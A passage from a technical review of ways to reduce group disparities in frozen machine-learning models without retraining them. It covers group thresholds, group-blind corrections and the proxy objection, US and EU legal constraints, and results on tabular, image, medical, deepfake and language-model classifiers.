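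For equal opportunity, f uses the probability that the applicant both belongs to the group and would repay. Equalized odds requires two bias scores, one for each true outcome, and the rule reverses a decision when their weighted sum exceeds 1. In a simulated example, Chen and colleagues found that tightening the permitted gap from 0.15 to 0.01 restored some decisions that the looser limit had reversed, so no single number ranks decisions by how much they contribute to the disparity under equalized odds.

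In practice the bank has to estimate these probabilities, with one model for the outcome and another for the group. It then chooses t by measuring the gap on people whose group and outcome it knows, so a poor group model mainly reduces accuracy. The gap among new people can still exceed the limit, but only by a sampling error that shrinks as the number of people with recorded groups grows.

### What blindness costs

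A group-blind correction has to change more decisions than a group-aware one to close the same gap, because some of its changes go to the wrong group. Suppose groups A and B are the same size and A is accepted less often. Accepting someone with a 90% chance of being in A narrows the gap, on average, 0.8 times as much as accepting a known member of A. For someone with a 60% chance, the figure is 0.2.

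In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) proved that applying separate thresholds for each group to the true probabilities is at least as accurate as any group-blind rule with the same acceptance rates. They also compared separate thresholds with a group-blind retraining method on five public datasets. In the table, the thresholds have the same accuracy as the retrained model.

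| Dataset (sensitive attribute) | p-rule, ordinary model | p-rule, retrained, group-blind | p-rule, group thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (sex) | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Marketing (marital status) | 0.82 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| Credit card default (sex) | 0.88 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Employee attrition (marital status) | 0.65 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Customer attrition (marital status) | 0.49 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

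These figures overstate the disadvantage of not knowing each person's group, because the retraining method had other weaknesses. It only approximates the fairness constraint and often can't reach parity. On the credit card data, it lowered accuracy from 82% to 74% and made the disparity slightly worse.

Comparing two versions of one method is cleaner, and in Di Gennaro and colleagues' experiments, group-aware linear post-processing did better than the group-blind version. Chen and colleagues' correction also did worse on COMPAS than a group-aware one, and its gaps on the test data were well above the limits they had set. They blame the small dataset, which left them 1,056 people for choosing t. On Adult, where they had 5,000, the gaps stayed below or close to the limits, and the correction had a better trade-off than the retraining method Lipton and colleagues tested.

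### The proxy objection

Lipton and colleagues also argue that a group-blind method can treat people differently by group while appearing not to. They discuss methods that retrain the classifier, but the argument applies equally to learned corrections such as RBMD and FRAPPÉ, because these make decisions using features correlated with the group.

If the features determine the group exactly, a group-blind rule can reproduce any group-aware one by inferring the group from them. Lipton and colleagues think such a rule should be no less legally suspect than one that uses the group openly. If the features predict the group imperfectly, the rule favours people who resemble the disadvantaged group, whether or not they belong to it.

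In a simulation of 2,000 job applicants, past hiring depended only on work experience, which averaged about 11 years for men and 5 for women. Women also had longer hair, which had never affected hiring. A group-blind method nearly equalised men's and women's hiring rates by favouring long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with at least 12 years of experience and hired long-haired men with much less.

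The second example uses real records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme in computer science. Faculty had approved men and women at nearly equal rates, so the researchers added bias by changing a quarter of the women's approvals to rejections. The other features, such as country and research interests, predicted gender only weakly, with an AUC of 0.59. In the test data, the group-blind method changed 43 admissions to rejections, and five of those applicants were women whose features resembled men's.

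*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) extends the admissions example. The method favours applicants in subfields that more women have chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over those in machine learning. This puts women who apply to work on machine learning at a disadvantage and may discourage other women from entering the field. It also gives developers a bad incentive, because a group-blind method performs better when they add features that predict the group but not the outcome.

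Group thresholds avoid these problems. A bank using them always accepts higher-scoring applicants first within each group, and it can lower the disadvantaged group's cut-off without raising anyone else's. RBMD is especially open to the objection because a negative factor reverses the ranking of the applicants who share it.

### How much of the objection survives?

The comparison with group thresholds matters only to a bank that can ask for people's groups and is allowed to use them. Other banks may have to choose between a group-blind correction and no correction.

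The choice of rule also affects how much harm the correction does. A rule based on bias scores leaves confident decisions unchanged, because reversing them would reduce accuracy the most. In the worked case, nobody with a score above 0.7 can lose a loan, however much they resemble group B. But applicant 4 does lose one, and one in five people like applicant 4 belongs to group A. The bank can prevent such losses by reversing only refusals, but it would then accept more people who will default.

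Neither measure makes the correction treat members of the same group equally. Applicants 1 and 2 could both belong to A, and both have a 45% chance of repaying, yet only one gets a loan. This is easier to accept if the correction is meant to bring the groups' overall rates closer together than if it is meant to compensate individual members of A for past discrimination.

Lipton and colleagues also concede that imbalanced or unrepresentative data can make the advantage of group thresholds hard to realise.

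### Averaging over both groups

Some frozen models take the sensitive attribute as an input. *CAFP* (counterfactual averaging for fair predictions; Arévalo and Oliva, 2026) corrects such a model by running it twice for each person, once with each value of the attribute, and averaging the two scores. If an applicant would score 0.40 as a member of group A and 0.52 as a member of group B, the corrected score is 0.46 either way. The method needs no training and can be used without data on the applicant's actual group.

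It removes only the direct effect of the attribute, as an example with two neighbourhoods shows.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Score as a member of A | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Score as a member of B | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Averaged score | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| Share of group A living there | 80% | 20% |
| Share of group B living there | 20% | 80% |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the frozen model accepts everyone in B and the 20% of A who live in the south, a gap of 80 points. After averaging, the bank accepts only people in the south, who make up 20% of A and 80% of B. A person's score no longer depends on their own group, but the gap is still 60 points because neighbourhood is correlated with group.

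Arévalo and Oliva acknowledge this and prove that averaging makes the scores independent of the group only if the other features are independent of it too. Their experiments show how much disparity can remain.

| Dataset and frozen model | Gap in favourable predictions, points | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, logistic regression | 18.7 → 11.6 | 84.6% → 84.3% |
| Adult, random forest | 19.3 → 18.4 | 84.1% → 84.5% |
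| Adult, boosted trees | 18.5 → 16.5 | 86.9% → 86.8% |
| COMPAS, logistic regression | 23.6 → 16.3 | 66.6% → 66.5% |
| COMPAS, random forest | 18.3 → 13.4 | 66.2% → 65.5% |
| COMPAS, boosted trees | 18.2 → 14.1 | 66.2% → 65.6% |

Accuracy hardly changes, but most of the gap remains in every row. Reject-option classification, which uses each person's group, cut the first gap to 4.6 points, but accuracy fell to 78.4%. The random forest on Adult may have improved so little because the features include whether someone is a husband or a wife, so changing the recorded sex gives the model little new information. Changing it also creates records that rarely occur in the training data, such as female husbands, and the model's scores for these may be unreliable.

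One of the paper's theoretical claims is wrong when other features correlate with the sensitive attribute. The paper claims that the remaining equalized-odds gap is at most half the average difference between a person's two scores, and suggests that practitioners use this limit to certify a model. If a model ignores the sensitive attribute, the two scores are identical and the limit is zero, but its error rates can still be very unequal across groups because of features like neighbourhood.

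### Employment law in the United States

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means basing a decision on a protected characteristic or intentionally using a proxy for one. Disparate impact means that a neutral practice disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. A group-aware correction reduces a disparity in outcomes by treating people differently based on their group, so it may remedy disparate impact but create disparate treatment.

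Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits both disparate treatment and disparate impact in employment. The Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims under it in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971. The four-fifths rule comes from guidelines on employee selection that federal agencies issued in 1978, which treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. This is a rule of thumb for hiring and promotion, so raising a model's p-rule to 0.8 doesn't make the model lawful. A lower value doesn't prove a violation either, since an employer can defend a practice as job-related.

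A more specific rule may apply to group thresholds in hiring. Since 1991, Title VII has forbidden employers to adjust the scores of employment-related tests, or to use different cut-offs for them, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. If a hiring model's score counts as such a test, this rule prohibits group thresholds almost explicitly.

The legality of group-blind corrections is less clear. Such corrections apply one formula to everyone, and Lipton and colleagues note that they fit the Supreme Court's 2009 ruling in *Ricci v. DeStefano*, which allows an employer to consider fairness to all groups when designing a test. But training a correction with race labels selects features partly because they predict race, and a rejected applicant could call this the intentional use of a proxy. Lipton and colleagues also caution that meeting a technical definition of equal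 treatment does not settle the legal question.

In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. An executive order can't repeal Title VII, so workers can still bring disparate-impact claims themselves, but federal agencies are less likely to bring them.

### Credit law in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and certain other characteristics. A lender that applied a separate cut-off to each race would be openly discriminating by race. From 1977, Regulation B, which implements the act, also recognised disparate impact, calling it the "effects test". The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed this test in April 2026 with a final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which took effect on 21 July.

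The dispute over whether ECOA allows disparate-impact claims is mostly about the statute's wording. The CFPB argues that a statute allows these claims when its text refers to the consequences of actions, and that ECOA's text does not. Opponents reply that the Supreme Court used ECOA's phrase "on the basis of" to describe disparate impact in *Griggs*. They also cite a 1976 Senate report that left courts free to consider the effects of a lender's practices, and a provision under which courts setting punitive damages consider whether a violation was intentional, which suggests that some are not. Commenters on the rule noted that the Ninth Circuit has held that ECOA allows disparate-impact claims, and that two other appeals courts have assumed it does without deciding the question.

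Four organisations are challenging the rule in *NFHA et al v. CFPB et al* (2026). Two of them, BLDS and SolasAI, sell bias testing to lenders and expect to lose business, National Mortgage News reports in *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws*. The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports. The rule therefore applies for now, and written arguments are scheduled to run until 12 January 2027. According to the blog, the losing side will probably appeal, and the Supreme Court may well side with the CFPB.

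The rule weakens lenders' legal reason to correct a model that doesn't use group membership but still produces unequal outcomes. Mortgage lenders still have such a reason, because the Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, and some state laws allow these claims for other loans.

The rule keeps the ban on disparate treatment, so group thresholds based on race or sex remain the riskiest correction. It also narrows the exception that let lenders run special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. For-profit lenders can no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex as a condition of eligibility for these programmes, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Consumer Advocacy Groups and Other Plaintiffs Challenge CFPB's Regulation B Subpart A* (2026).

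The legal status of group-blind corrections is again uncertain. One of the CFPB's reasons for the rule was a concern that disparate-impact liability leads lenders to consider prohibited characteristics when they develop their policies. Training a correction on race labels arguably does this. Some of the rule's supporters also wrote that a lender who intentionally uses a proxy to discriminate would still be liable. They were referring to lenders who exclude a group, and it is unsettled whether a court would also hold a lender liable for using proxies to narrow a gap.

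### The EU AI Act

In the EU, the first obstacle is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts the processing of "special categories" of personal data. These include ethnic origin, religion and health, but not sex or age. The AI Act originally made an exception only for providers of high-risk AI systems, the companies that develop them or put them on the market. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, replaced this exception with a new Article 4a, which also covers other AI systems and deployers, the organisations that use a system. The amendment matters for correcting frozen models because a bank that buys a credit model and wants to correct its outputs is typically a deployer.

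The processing must be "strictly necessary" for detecting and correcting bias. The European Commission had proposed a weaker test of simple necessity. In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities recommended keeping the strict test, as National Law Review reports. Lawmakers then reinstated it, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Other conditions also affect the choice of correction.

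| Condition in Article 4a | Likely consequence |
|---|---|
| Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective | The bank has to explain why it needs real records of ethnicity |
| Strict access controls and limits on reuse | Group labels have to stay out of the bank's other systems |
| No transfer to other parties, and no access by them | The bank can train a correction itself, but probably can't send the labels to the vendor for retraining |
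| Deletion once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends | A group-blind correction keeps working after deletion, while group thresholds need the group of every new applicant |

The last condition makes it hard to justify separate thresholds for each ethnic group under Article 4a. The regulation describes the processing as exceptional, which weakens the argument that the bias is never finally corrected while new applicants keep arriving. If a group-blind correction achieves nearly the same result, the bank would also struggle to show that using everyone's ethnicity is strictly necessary.

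Article 4a settles only whether the bank may process the data. EU and national equality law determine whether a loan decision may depend on someone's group or on a proxy for it. The article also does not require deployers to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems, which include most credit scoring, will have to do so, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendments postponed the deadlines for these systems to 2027 and 2028. Providers can already use Article 4a to prepare.

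## Does the approach work for image, text and language models?

Researchers have narrowed gaps between groups in image and text classifiers without retraining them, but there is much less evidence than for tabular data. On tabular data, setting separate thresholds for each group matched every retraining method that Cruz and Hardt tested. Few studies compare a correction with full retraining on the same images or texts. In some of the main image experiments, the classifier predicts whether annotators called a celebrity attractive, a task with no practical value.

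### Why results on tables may not carry over

Group thresholds do well on large tables partly because the scores of boosted trees are close to true probabilities. Deep networks often give scores near 0 or 1, even when they are wrong. Many people then get almost the same score, so group thresholds require more random decisions. Extreme scores also don't show which decisions are borderline, and therefore which ones a correction could reverse with the least loss of accuracy.

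The raw input is also harder to use. An all-features correction for loan applicants might take a few dozen columns, while a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size, consists of 150,528 numbers. A small network can't learn much from that many numbers if it has only a few thousand examples. Corrections for images and text can instead use an embedding, a list of a few hundred or a few thousand numbers that a large pretrained network computes from the input.

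Retraining an image or language model also takes far more computation than training a small network for Adult, which takes about a minute. The model's owner usually starts from a network that someone else trained on millions of examples, and may have neither the data nor the hardware to repeat that training.

### Correcting the outputs of image classifiers

Alabdulmohsin and Lucic tested their correction on CelebA, a set of 202,599 photographs of celebrities. The correction gives each group its own cut-off, with a band of random decisions above it. The networks predicted the "attractive" label, and the goal was demographic parity between the sexes. Alabdulmohsin and Lucic don't endorse this task and used it because it shows a bias by sex.

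| Network | Gap, points | Accuracy | Accuracy with Hardt and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, trained from scratch | 43 → 1 | 77.8% → 71.3% | 65.9% |
| ResNet50, pretrained | 40 → 2 | 79.7% → 71.7% | 67.5% |
| MobileNet, trained from scratch | 35 → 1 | 76.9% → 71.8% | 66.4% |
| MobileNet, pretrained | 38 → 0.2 | 79.3% → 72.8% | 67.5% |

The correction removed nearly all of the gap but lowered accuracy by five to eight points. Any method that closes the gap would lose accuracy here, because the annotators' labels differ by 33 points between men and women. With equal numbers of each, even a classifier that could match every label would have to get 16.5% of the photographs wrong to reach parity.

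Random decisions were necessary. Reject-option classification, which makes none, left gaps of 8 to 15 points in three of the four networks because most scores were at the extremes. The method of Hardt and colleagues, which does randomise, closed the gap but was four to five points less accurate than the new correction. This is surprising, since both methods choose randomised group thresholds for the same scores. The difference may come from the software package that supplied the older method.

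Alabdulmohsin and Lucic did not retrain any network for fairness on CelebA, so the table can't show whether retraining would have kept more accuracy. On Adult, their correction and Reductions, a retraining method, were about equally accurate (84.4% and 83.9% with random forests, 83.0% and 83.3% with logistic regression). When they added bias only to the training data in a dataset of credit card customers, the correction raised a random forest's accuracy from 81.2% to 81.8%. A correction can therefore improve accuracy when the training data is biased but the cases the model will face are not.

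They also ran 768 experiments on scale, with 16 pretrained networks and 12 image tasks. In each experiment they trained a linear classifier on the network's features and then corrected its outputs. Larger networks made fewer errors after correction, and so did networks pretrained on more images, with the best results from a set of 300 million. But larger networks also tend to make fewer errors before correction. The plots show the errors after correction, not how many the correction added, so they don't establish that larger networks lose less accuracy when corrected.

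### Changing the weights instead of the outputs

An owner who has the network's weights can do more than adjust its outputs.

| What the owner can access | What the owner can change |
|---|---|
| Yes-or-no answers | Reverse some answers at random, at a different rate in each group |
| Scores | Move the cut-offs, or add to or multiply the logit |
| Features entering the last layer | Refit the weighted sum that produces the logit |
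| All the weights | Fine-tune or remove any part of the network |

Savani, White and Govindarajulu (2020), in *Intra-Processing Methods for Debiasing Neural Networks*, gave the name "intra-processing" to methods that take a trained network and a second dataset and change the weights to reduce bias. They looked for the weights with the highest balanced accuracy, which is the average of the true positive and true negative rates. Any weights that left a group gap of 5 points or more scored zero. They proposed three ways to search:

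- Random perturbation multiplies every weight by a random number close to 1, picks the best cut-off for the result, and repeats. It keeps the best version it finds.
- Layerwise optimisation changes one layer at a time. It uses boosted trees to predict, from the weights tried so far, which ones to try next.
- Adversarial fine-tuning trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the size of the group gap in a small batch of cases. The real gap has no useful gradient, but the critic's estimate does. The main network then trains on its ordinary prediction loss, multiplied by a factor that grows as the estimated gap exceeds the limit.

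The critic differs from RBMD's adversary, which predicts each person's group. Savani and colleagues also adapted this older kind of adversary for fine-tuning, mainly by lowering the learning rate.

They tested the methods on Adult, COMPAS, a bank's marketing data and CelebA, and concluded that intra-processing clearly outperformed three post-processing methods. They acknowledged that the comparison was uneven, because their own methods optimised the exact objective used to rank the methods, while each post-processing method targeted only its own fairness criterion.

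The CelebA result is weaker than it looks. Adversarial fine-tuning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.91 to 0.92 at recognising smiles in three runs, compared with 0.53 to 0.59 for random perturbation and 0.51 to 0.53 for layerwise optimisation. But the starting network had barely learned the task, scoring only 0.52 to 0.54, where 0.5 is chance. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from learning to recognise smiles. The post-processing figures are also hard to interpret. Equalized-odds post-processing scored 0.98, far above the network it was correcting, and a high score counts as a success only if the gap also stayed below 5 points.

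Savani and colleagues trained the same network with ten random seeds on each of three datasets, and the amount of bias varied about ten times as much as the accuracy. An owner who can train the network several times may therefore find a less biased one to start from just by choosing among the results.

*Debiasing Deep Chest X-Ray Classifiers using Intra- and Post-processing Methods* (Marcinkevičs, Ozkan and Vogt, 2022) simplifies the approach. It replaces the critic with the difference between the groups' mean scores, which is differentiable, and fine-tunes the network for a few passes over the data to reduce that difference. A second method in the paper switches off the internal units that contribute most to the difference.

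On the tabular data, neither fine-tuning the model nor adjusting only its outputs was consistently better. On the Adult dataset, fine-tuning cut the parity gap from 32 points to 1 but lowered balanced accuracy from 0.82 to 0.66, while reject-option classification cut the gap to 4 points with a balanced accuracy of 0.79. For predicting deaths in hospital, with type of insurance as the sensitive attribute, fine-tuning cut the gap from 19 points to 1 with a balanced accuracy of 0.73. Equalized-odds post-processing reduced the gap equally well, but its balanced accuracy was 0.57, not much better than guessing.

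### Retraining only the last layer

Retraining takes less compute if every layer except the last is frozen. *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks* (2023) reports, from experiments on CelebA, that retraining the last layer on reweighted data is enough to make a deep network fairer.

This is close to an additive correction. The last layer computes the logit as w·φ(x) + b, where φ(x) is the list of features from the layers before it. If retraining changes the weights to w′ and b′, the new logit is

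z′(x) = z(x) + (w′ − w)·φ(x) + (b′ − b).

Retraining the last layer adds a weighted sum of the embedding's features to the frozen logit, and FRAPPÉ does the same when its correction is linear in those features. Because the last layer is itself a logistic regression, the theorem of Ţifrea and colleagues applies to it, and under the theorem's conditions the two methods give the same result. Neither can match full retraining if the earlier layers have discarded important information. For example, if those layers discard a sign of pneumonia that is common in only one group, changing the last layer's weights can't recover it.

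Making the last layer more accurate does not always make it fairer. Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, trained three kinds of classifier on the features of one frozen X-ray network, without a fairness penalty. The most elaborate kind, which pools features from several layers, was the most accurate, but it did not consistently narrow the gaps between groups. Features from the early layers contained the least information about race but led to the largest gaps. Removing group information from an embedding may therefore do little to make the decisions fairer.

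### Medical images

Marcinkevičs and colleagues give the most direct comparison between correcting outputs and changing weights. They used a public collection of chest X-rays from 65,379 patients. One task was to detect pneumonia, where true positive rates differed between white patients and Hispanic or Latino patients.

| Method | What it uses | Gap in true positive rate, points | Balanced accuracy |
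|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 14 | 0.73 |
| Equalized-odds post-processing | Decisions and ethnicity | 0 | 0.70 |
| Reject-option classification | Scores and ethnicity | 7 | 0.65 |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | Weights | 13 | 0.70 |
| Switching off units | Weights | 9 | 0.71 |
| Fine-tuning on the mean difference | Weights | 8 | 0.71 |

These are averages over 20 random splits of the data for one network, VGG-16, and the gaps typically varied by 5 or 6 points from split to split. A second network, ResNet-18, gave similar results. Only equalized-odds post-processing closed the gap, and it needs each patient's ethnicity at the time of diagnosis. Marcinkevičs and colleagues suggest that ethnicity may be hard to detect from an X-ray, in which case a method that isn't given ethnicity would have little information for correcting the gap. They also had only about 1,000 images for the correction. On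 another task, where the sensitive attribute was sex and the initial gap was 5 points, switching off units removed the gap and lowered balanced accuracy only from 0.77 to 0.76.

They advise retraining from scratch or correcting the outputs when the initial bias is large and there is little data for fine-tuning. This advice also draws on their results for Adult and synthetic data. When the original classifier was very biased, their methods either lowered accuracy considerably or failed to remove the bias. The evidence for medical images is limited to two diagnoses from one collection.

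Full retraining has also worked on medical images. *Improving model fairness in image-based computer-aided diagnosis* reports that retraining reduced its measure of unfairness by more than 35% across four tasks, while overall performance (AUC) typically stayed within 1% of the ordinary model's. In *Explainable AI for chest radiographs*, retraining with an adversary and balanced sampling reduced the excess of false pneumonia alarms among women. But sensitivity improved more for men than for women, so the gap in missed cases widened.

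Evidence on correcting outputs is weaker elsewhere in medicine. *Challenges in Reducing Bias Using Post-Processing Fairness for Breast Cancer Stage Classification* found no consistent effect across eight networks, but the test set for the two-class task had only nine biopsies from non-white patients, so one changed decision would move that group's accuracy by 11 points. In *Evaluating and mitigating unfairness in multimodal remote mental health assessments*, using a separate threshold for each group made error rates more equal but lowered the F1 score by 0.06 on average. The F1 score measures how well a classifier finds positive cases without raising false alarms. None of these studies compares output correction, last-layer retraining and full retraining on the same images.

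### Deepfake detectors

Deepfake detectors classify a face as real or fake, and their error rates differ by sex and ethnicity. Brown and Russell (2026), in *Toward Calibrated, Fair, and accurate Deepfake Detection*, corrected frozen detectors with a small network that computes a new logit from the detector's logit and a 512-number face embedding from a separate frozen model. For similar faces, the network roughly rescales the old logit by the same learned factor and adds the same constant.

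The correction is trained without group labels or a fairness penalty, by minimising ordinary prediction error on data held back from the detector's training. The idea is that the detector is systematically too confident or too cautious about some kinds of face, and that fixing those errors will also narrow the gaps between groups. In one detector, the correction cut the average difference between scores and actual frequencies by 73%.

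The table compares learned rescaling with DAG-FDD, which retrains the detector to do better on its worst cases and also needs no group labels. Each gap is the largest difference between any two of 14 groups defined by sex and ethnicity. Another classifier assigned people to these groups from their photographs, so some are probably in the wrong group.

| Detector | Accuracy | Worst group's accuracy | False positive gap, points | True positive gap, points |
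|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet, frozen | 92.9% | 91.7% | 5.7 | 15.8 |
| MobileNet, corrected | 95.8% | 94.0% | 5.4 | 14.9 |
| MobileNet, retrained | 95.9% | 94.4% | 4.3 | 12.5 |
| Xception, frozen | 94.9% | 92.9% | 5.3 | 15.4 |
| Xception, corrected | 95.6% | 94.1% | 6.3 | 14.0 |
| Xception, retrained | 97.1% | 95.2% | 2.1 | 13.1 |

Unlike most fairness methods, the correction made both detectors more accurate, but it barely narrowed the gaps, and one of them widened. Brown and Russell tested four retraining methods on each detector, and in seven of the eight cases retraining left a smaller total gap than the correction did. The correction can also improve a retrained detector. It raised the retrained Xception's accuracy to 97.5% and cut its total gap from 15.2 points to 13.0, although the gap grew in some other combinations.

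Brown and Russell set a separate threshold for each of the 14 groups to maximize the worst group's accuracy, but on new images, Xception's worst-group accuracy fell from 92.9% to 87.0%. The thresholds evidently fitted peculiarities of the validation data, a bigger risk with 14 groups than with two.

The results also depend on the kind of fake. When Brown and Russell tested the detectors on a manipulation missing from the training data, the correction raised Xception's accuracy from 41% to 64%, but the sum of its two gaps grew from 58 points to 96. With MobileNet, accuracy rose from 48% to 60% and the sum fell from 107 points to 87. Xception's ability to rank fakes above real faces hardly improved (its AUC went from 0.58 to 0.60), so its accuracy probably rose because the cut-off was better placed.

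### Skin tone as a continuous attribute

Skin tone has no natural groups, so anyone who wants to use group corrections must first decide where to divide it. Shilova, Malherbe and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables*, choose the divisions that reveal the most unequal treatment. With two groups, their method maximises

π(1 − π) × (difference in favourable rates)²,

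where π is the share of people in one group. A split that separates 10% of people with a gap of 40 points scores 0.09 × 0.16 = 0.014. An even split with a gap of 30 points scores 0.25 × 0.09 = 0.023, so the method prefers it. The first factor stops the method from picking a tiny group whose rate may be extreme by chance.

They applied this to a network that predicted the "attractive" label for 84,602 photographs of women in CelebA, then adjusted the scores in each group towards a common distribution. They measured the remaining disparity by the maximal correlation between prediction and skin tone, which is zero when the two are independent.

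| Groups used for the correction | Accuracy | Maximal correlation with skin tone |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 79.3% | 0.126 |
| Fitzpatrick scale, a standard set of six skin types | 78.2% | 0.095 |
| Groups chosen by the new method | 78.1% | 0.039 |

The choice of groups greatly affected the remaining disparity but barely changed accuracy. The correction needs each person's skin tone at decision time, but here a proprietary model estimates it from the photograph, so nobody has to ask for it. Shilova and colleagues did not compare the correction with retraining.

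### Models that match images with text

CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image, can classify photographs without any training on the task. *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (2026) compares several earlier methods for removing bias from such models. Four of them, which alter CLIP's representations, lowered the F1 score on CelebA from 61 to between 56 and 57, and the largest gap in error rates from 30 points to between 21 and 25. The tradeoff was worse on FACET, another collection of photographs, where they lowered F1 by 8 to 11 points and the largest gap by less than 2 points out of 49.

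Fine-tuning CLIP for fairness has not clearly done better. *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"* (2025) reran experiments with one such method and found that the method's results often differed from those of ordinary fine-tuning by less than the standard deviation between runs.

### Language models

A language model can act as a classifier if the user describes a case in words and asks a multiple-choice question. The model's probabilities for the answers serve as scores. Many of the strongest models are available only through an interface, so users can't retrain them or see their embeddings.

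In *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, Xian, Wan and Zhao correct such models by asking them about a person's group as well as the outcome. For a person in the Adult data, they ask the model whether the person's income exceeds $50,000, and then what the person's sex would be in each case. For example, the model might give a 60% chance that the income is high, a 20% chance that the person is a woman if it is high, and a 50% chance that the person is a woman if it is low.

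| | Woman | Man |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 |
| Low income | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 |

The best group-blind rule for demographic parity or equalized odds would need only these four numbers if they were the true probabilities. They are not, so Xian, Wan and Zhao first refit them to labelled examples with logistic regression. They then train a small fair classifier on the refitted numbers, using linear post-processing, Reductions or MinDiff.

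Learned rescaling worked with all four language models tested, GPT-4o and three open models. The tests used Adult, the ACS income task, COMPAS, short biographies (predicting occupation, with sex as the sensitive attribute) and online comments (detecting toxicity, with the religion mentioned as the sensitive attribute). With the open models, rescaling gave better trade-offs between accuracy and fairness than fair classifiers trained on the models' embeddings, probably because the training sets were small. An embedding from the smallest model has 4,096 numbers per person, while the main Adult experiment had only 2,000 people to train on.

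On Adult, the four probabilities did best with fewer than 1,000 examples but then stopped improving. Classifiers trained on the original table overtook them, and the embeddings did best with the most data. The method is therefore most useful when labelled examples are scarce, and even a large language model has no lasting advantage on a table like Adult.

Leaving out the question about the group usually made the results worse. The exceptions were COMPAS, where the model was poor at predicting race, and the biographies, where the probabilities of 28 occupations were already enough to predict a person's sex with a balanced accuracy of 0.88. Including the question also makes the proxy objection from the previous section hard to avoid, since the system explicitly predicts each person's group before making a decision.

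Prompting is the simplest alternative. *Inducing Group Fairness in Prompt-Based Language Model Decisions* (2024) tested three instructions for judging whether comments are toxic. The plainest was "Please be as fair as possible when making a decision", and the other two name religious groups in general or one group in particular. Group fairness is hard to achieve this way because it is a property of many decisions together, and the model judges one comment at a time. Prompting also lacks the setting that a correction or a fairness penalty would give the user for trading accuracy against disparity. Xian, Wan and Zhao add that the effects of such prompts can be inconsistent, and that a user whose prompt fails can only try another.

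Fine-tuning does offer such a setting, but it requires access to the weights and has mostly involved small open models. Xian, Wan and Zhao did not compare their correction with fairness prompts or with fine-tuning of the whole model, so it remains unclear which of the three works best. *Ensemble Debiasing Across Class and Sample Levels for Fairer Prompting Accuracy* (2025) also reweights a frozen model's answer probabilities, but it addresses a different problem. It aims to make the model equally accurate across classes, such as sports and business news, rather than across groups of people.

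## When does a correction fail or do harm?

A correction can widen the gap between groups. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (September 2026), the independent researcher Nithin Narla set group-specific thresholds for demographic parity on 21 trained models, and the gap grew in nine of them.

The models were logistic regressions, random forests and boosted trees, trained without a fairness constraint. Narla chose the thresholds with ThresholdOptimizer, a program in the Fairlearn toolkit based on the method of Hardt and colleagues. The table gives the gap before and after correction, in percentage points. With more than two groups, the gap is the difference between the highest and lowest group rates of positive predictions.

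| Task (groups) | Logistic regression | Random forest | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (race) | 54.5 → 71.4 | 56.8 → 71.4 | 85.7 → 57.1 |
| ACS income (race) | 30.1 → 34.8 | 29.0 → 19.3 | 30.2 → 37.3 |
| Law School (race) | 32.9 → 1.1 | | 35.1 → 3.0 |
| Law School, second version (race) | 32.9 → 1.0 | 33.6 → 1.2 | 34.2 → 1.4 |
| School maths results (sex) | 21.2 → 1.0 | 23.5 → 36.3 | 23.7 → 21.5 |
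| Heavy use of medical care (race) | 6.9 → 1.3 | 8.9 → 25.3 | 9.2 → 1.3 |
| Default on Lending Club loans (income quartile) | 1.8 → 1.9 | | 2.4 → 1.8 |
| Default on farm-business loans (type of business) | 0.5 → 1.6 | | 0.9 → 3.1 |

The thresholds narrowed the gap in 9 of the 14 cases that started above 20 points, but widened it in 3 of the 4 that started below 5. Narla therefore advises owners to measure a model's disparity before deciding to correct it. The eight evaluations cover only seven datasets, because the two Law School rows use the same records. Counting those records once leaves 6 successes out of 11 or 7 out of 12, depending on which row is kept.

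### Small groups and memorised data

Most of the failures above 20 points come from tiny groups. The COMPAS test data contain seven Asian defendants and one Native American, and the gaps of 85.7, 71.4 and 57.1 points equal six, five and four sevenths. A different decision about one Asian defendant can therefore move the gap by 14 points. The ACS test data include only five Alaska Native respondents.

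Narla remeasured the gaps after excluding groups of fewer than 30 people, which removed 8 of the 1,235 COMPAS test records and 30 of the 20,000 ACS records. The thresholds then narrowed the gap for all six models on these datasets, and successes rose from 9 of 14 to 13 of 14.

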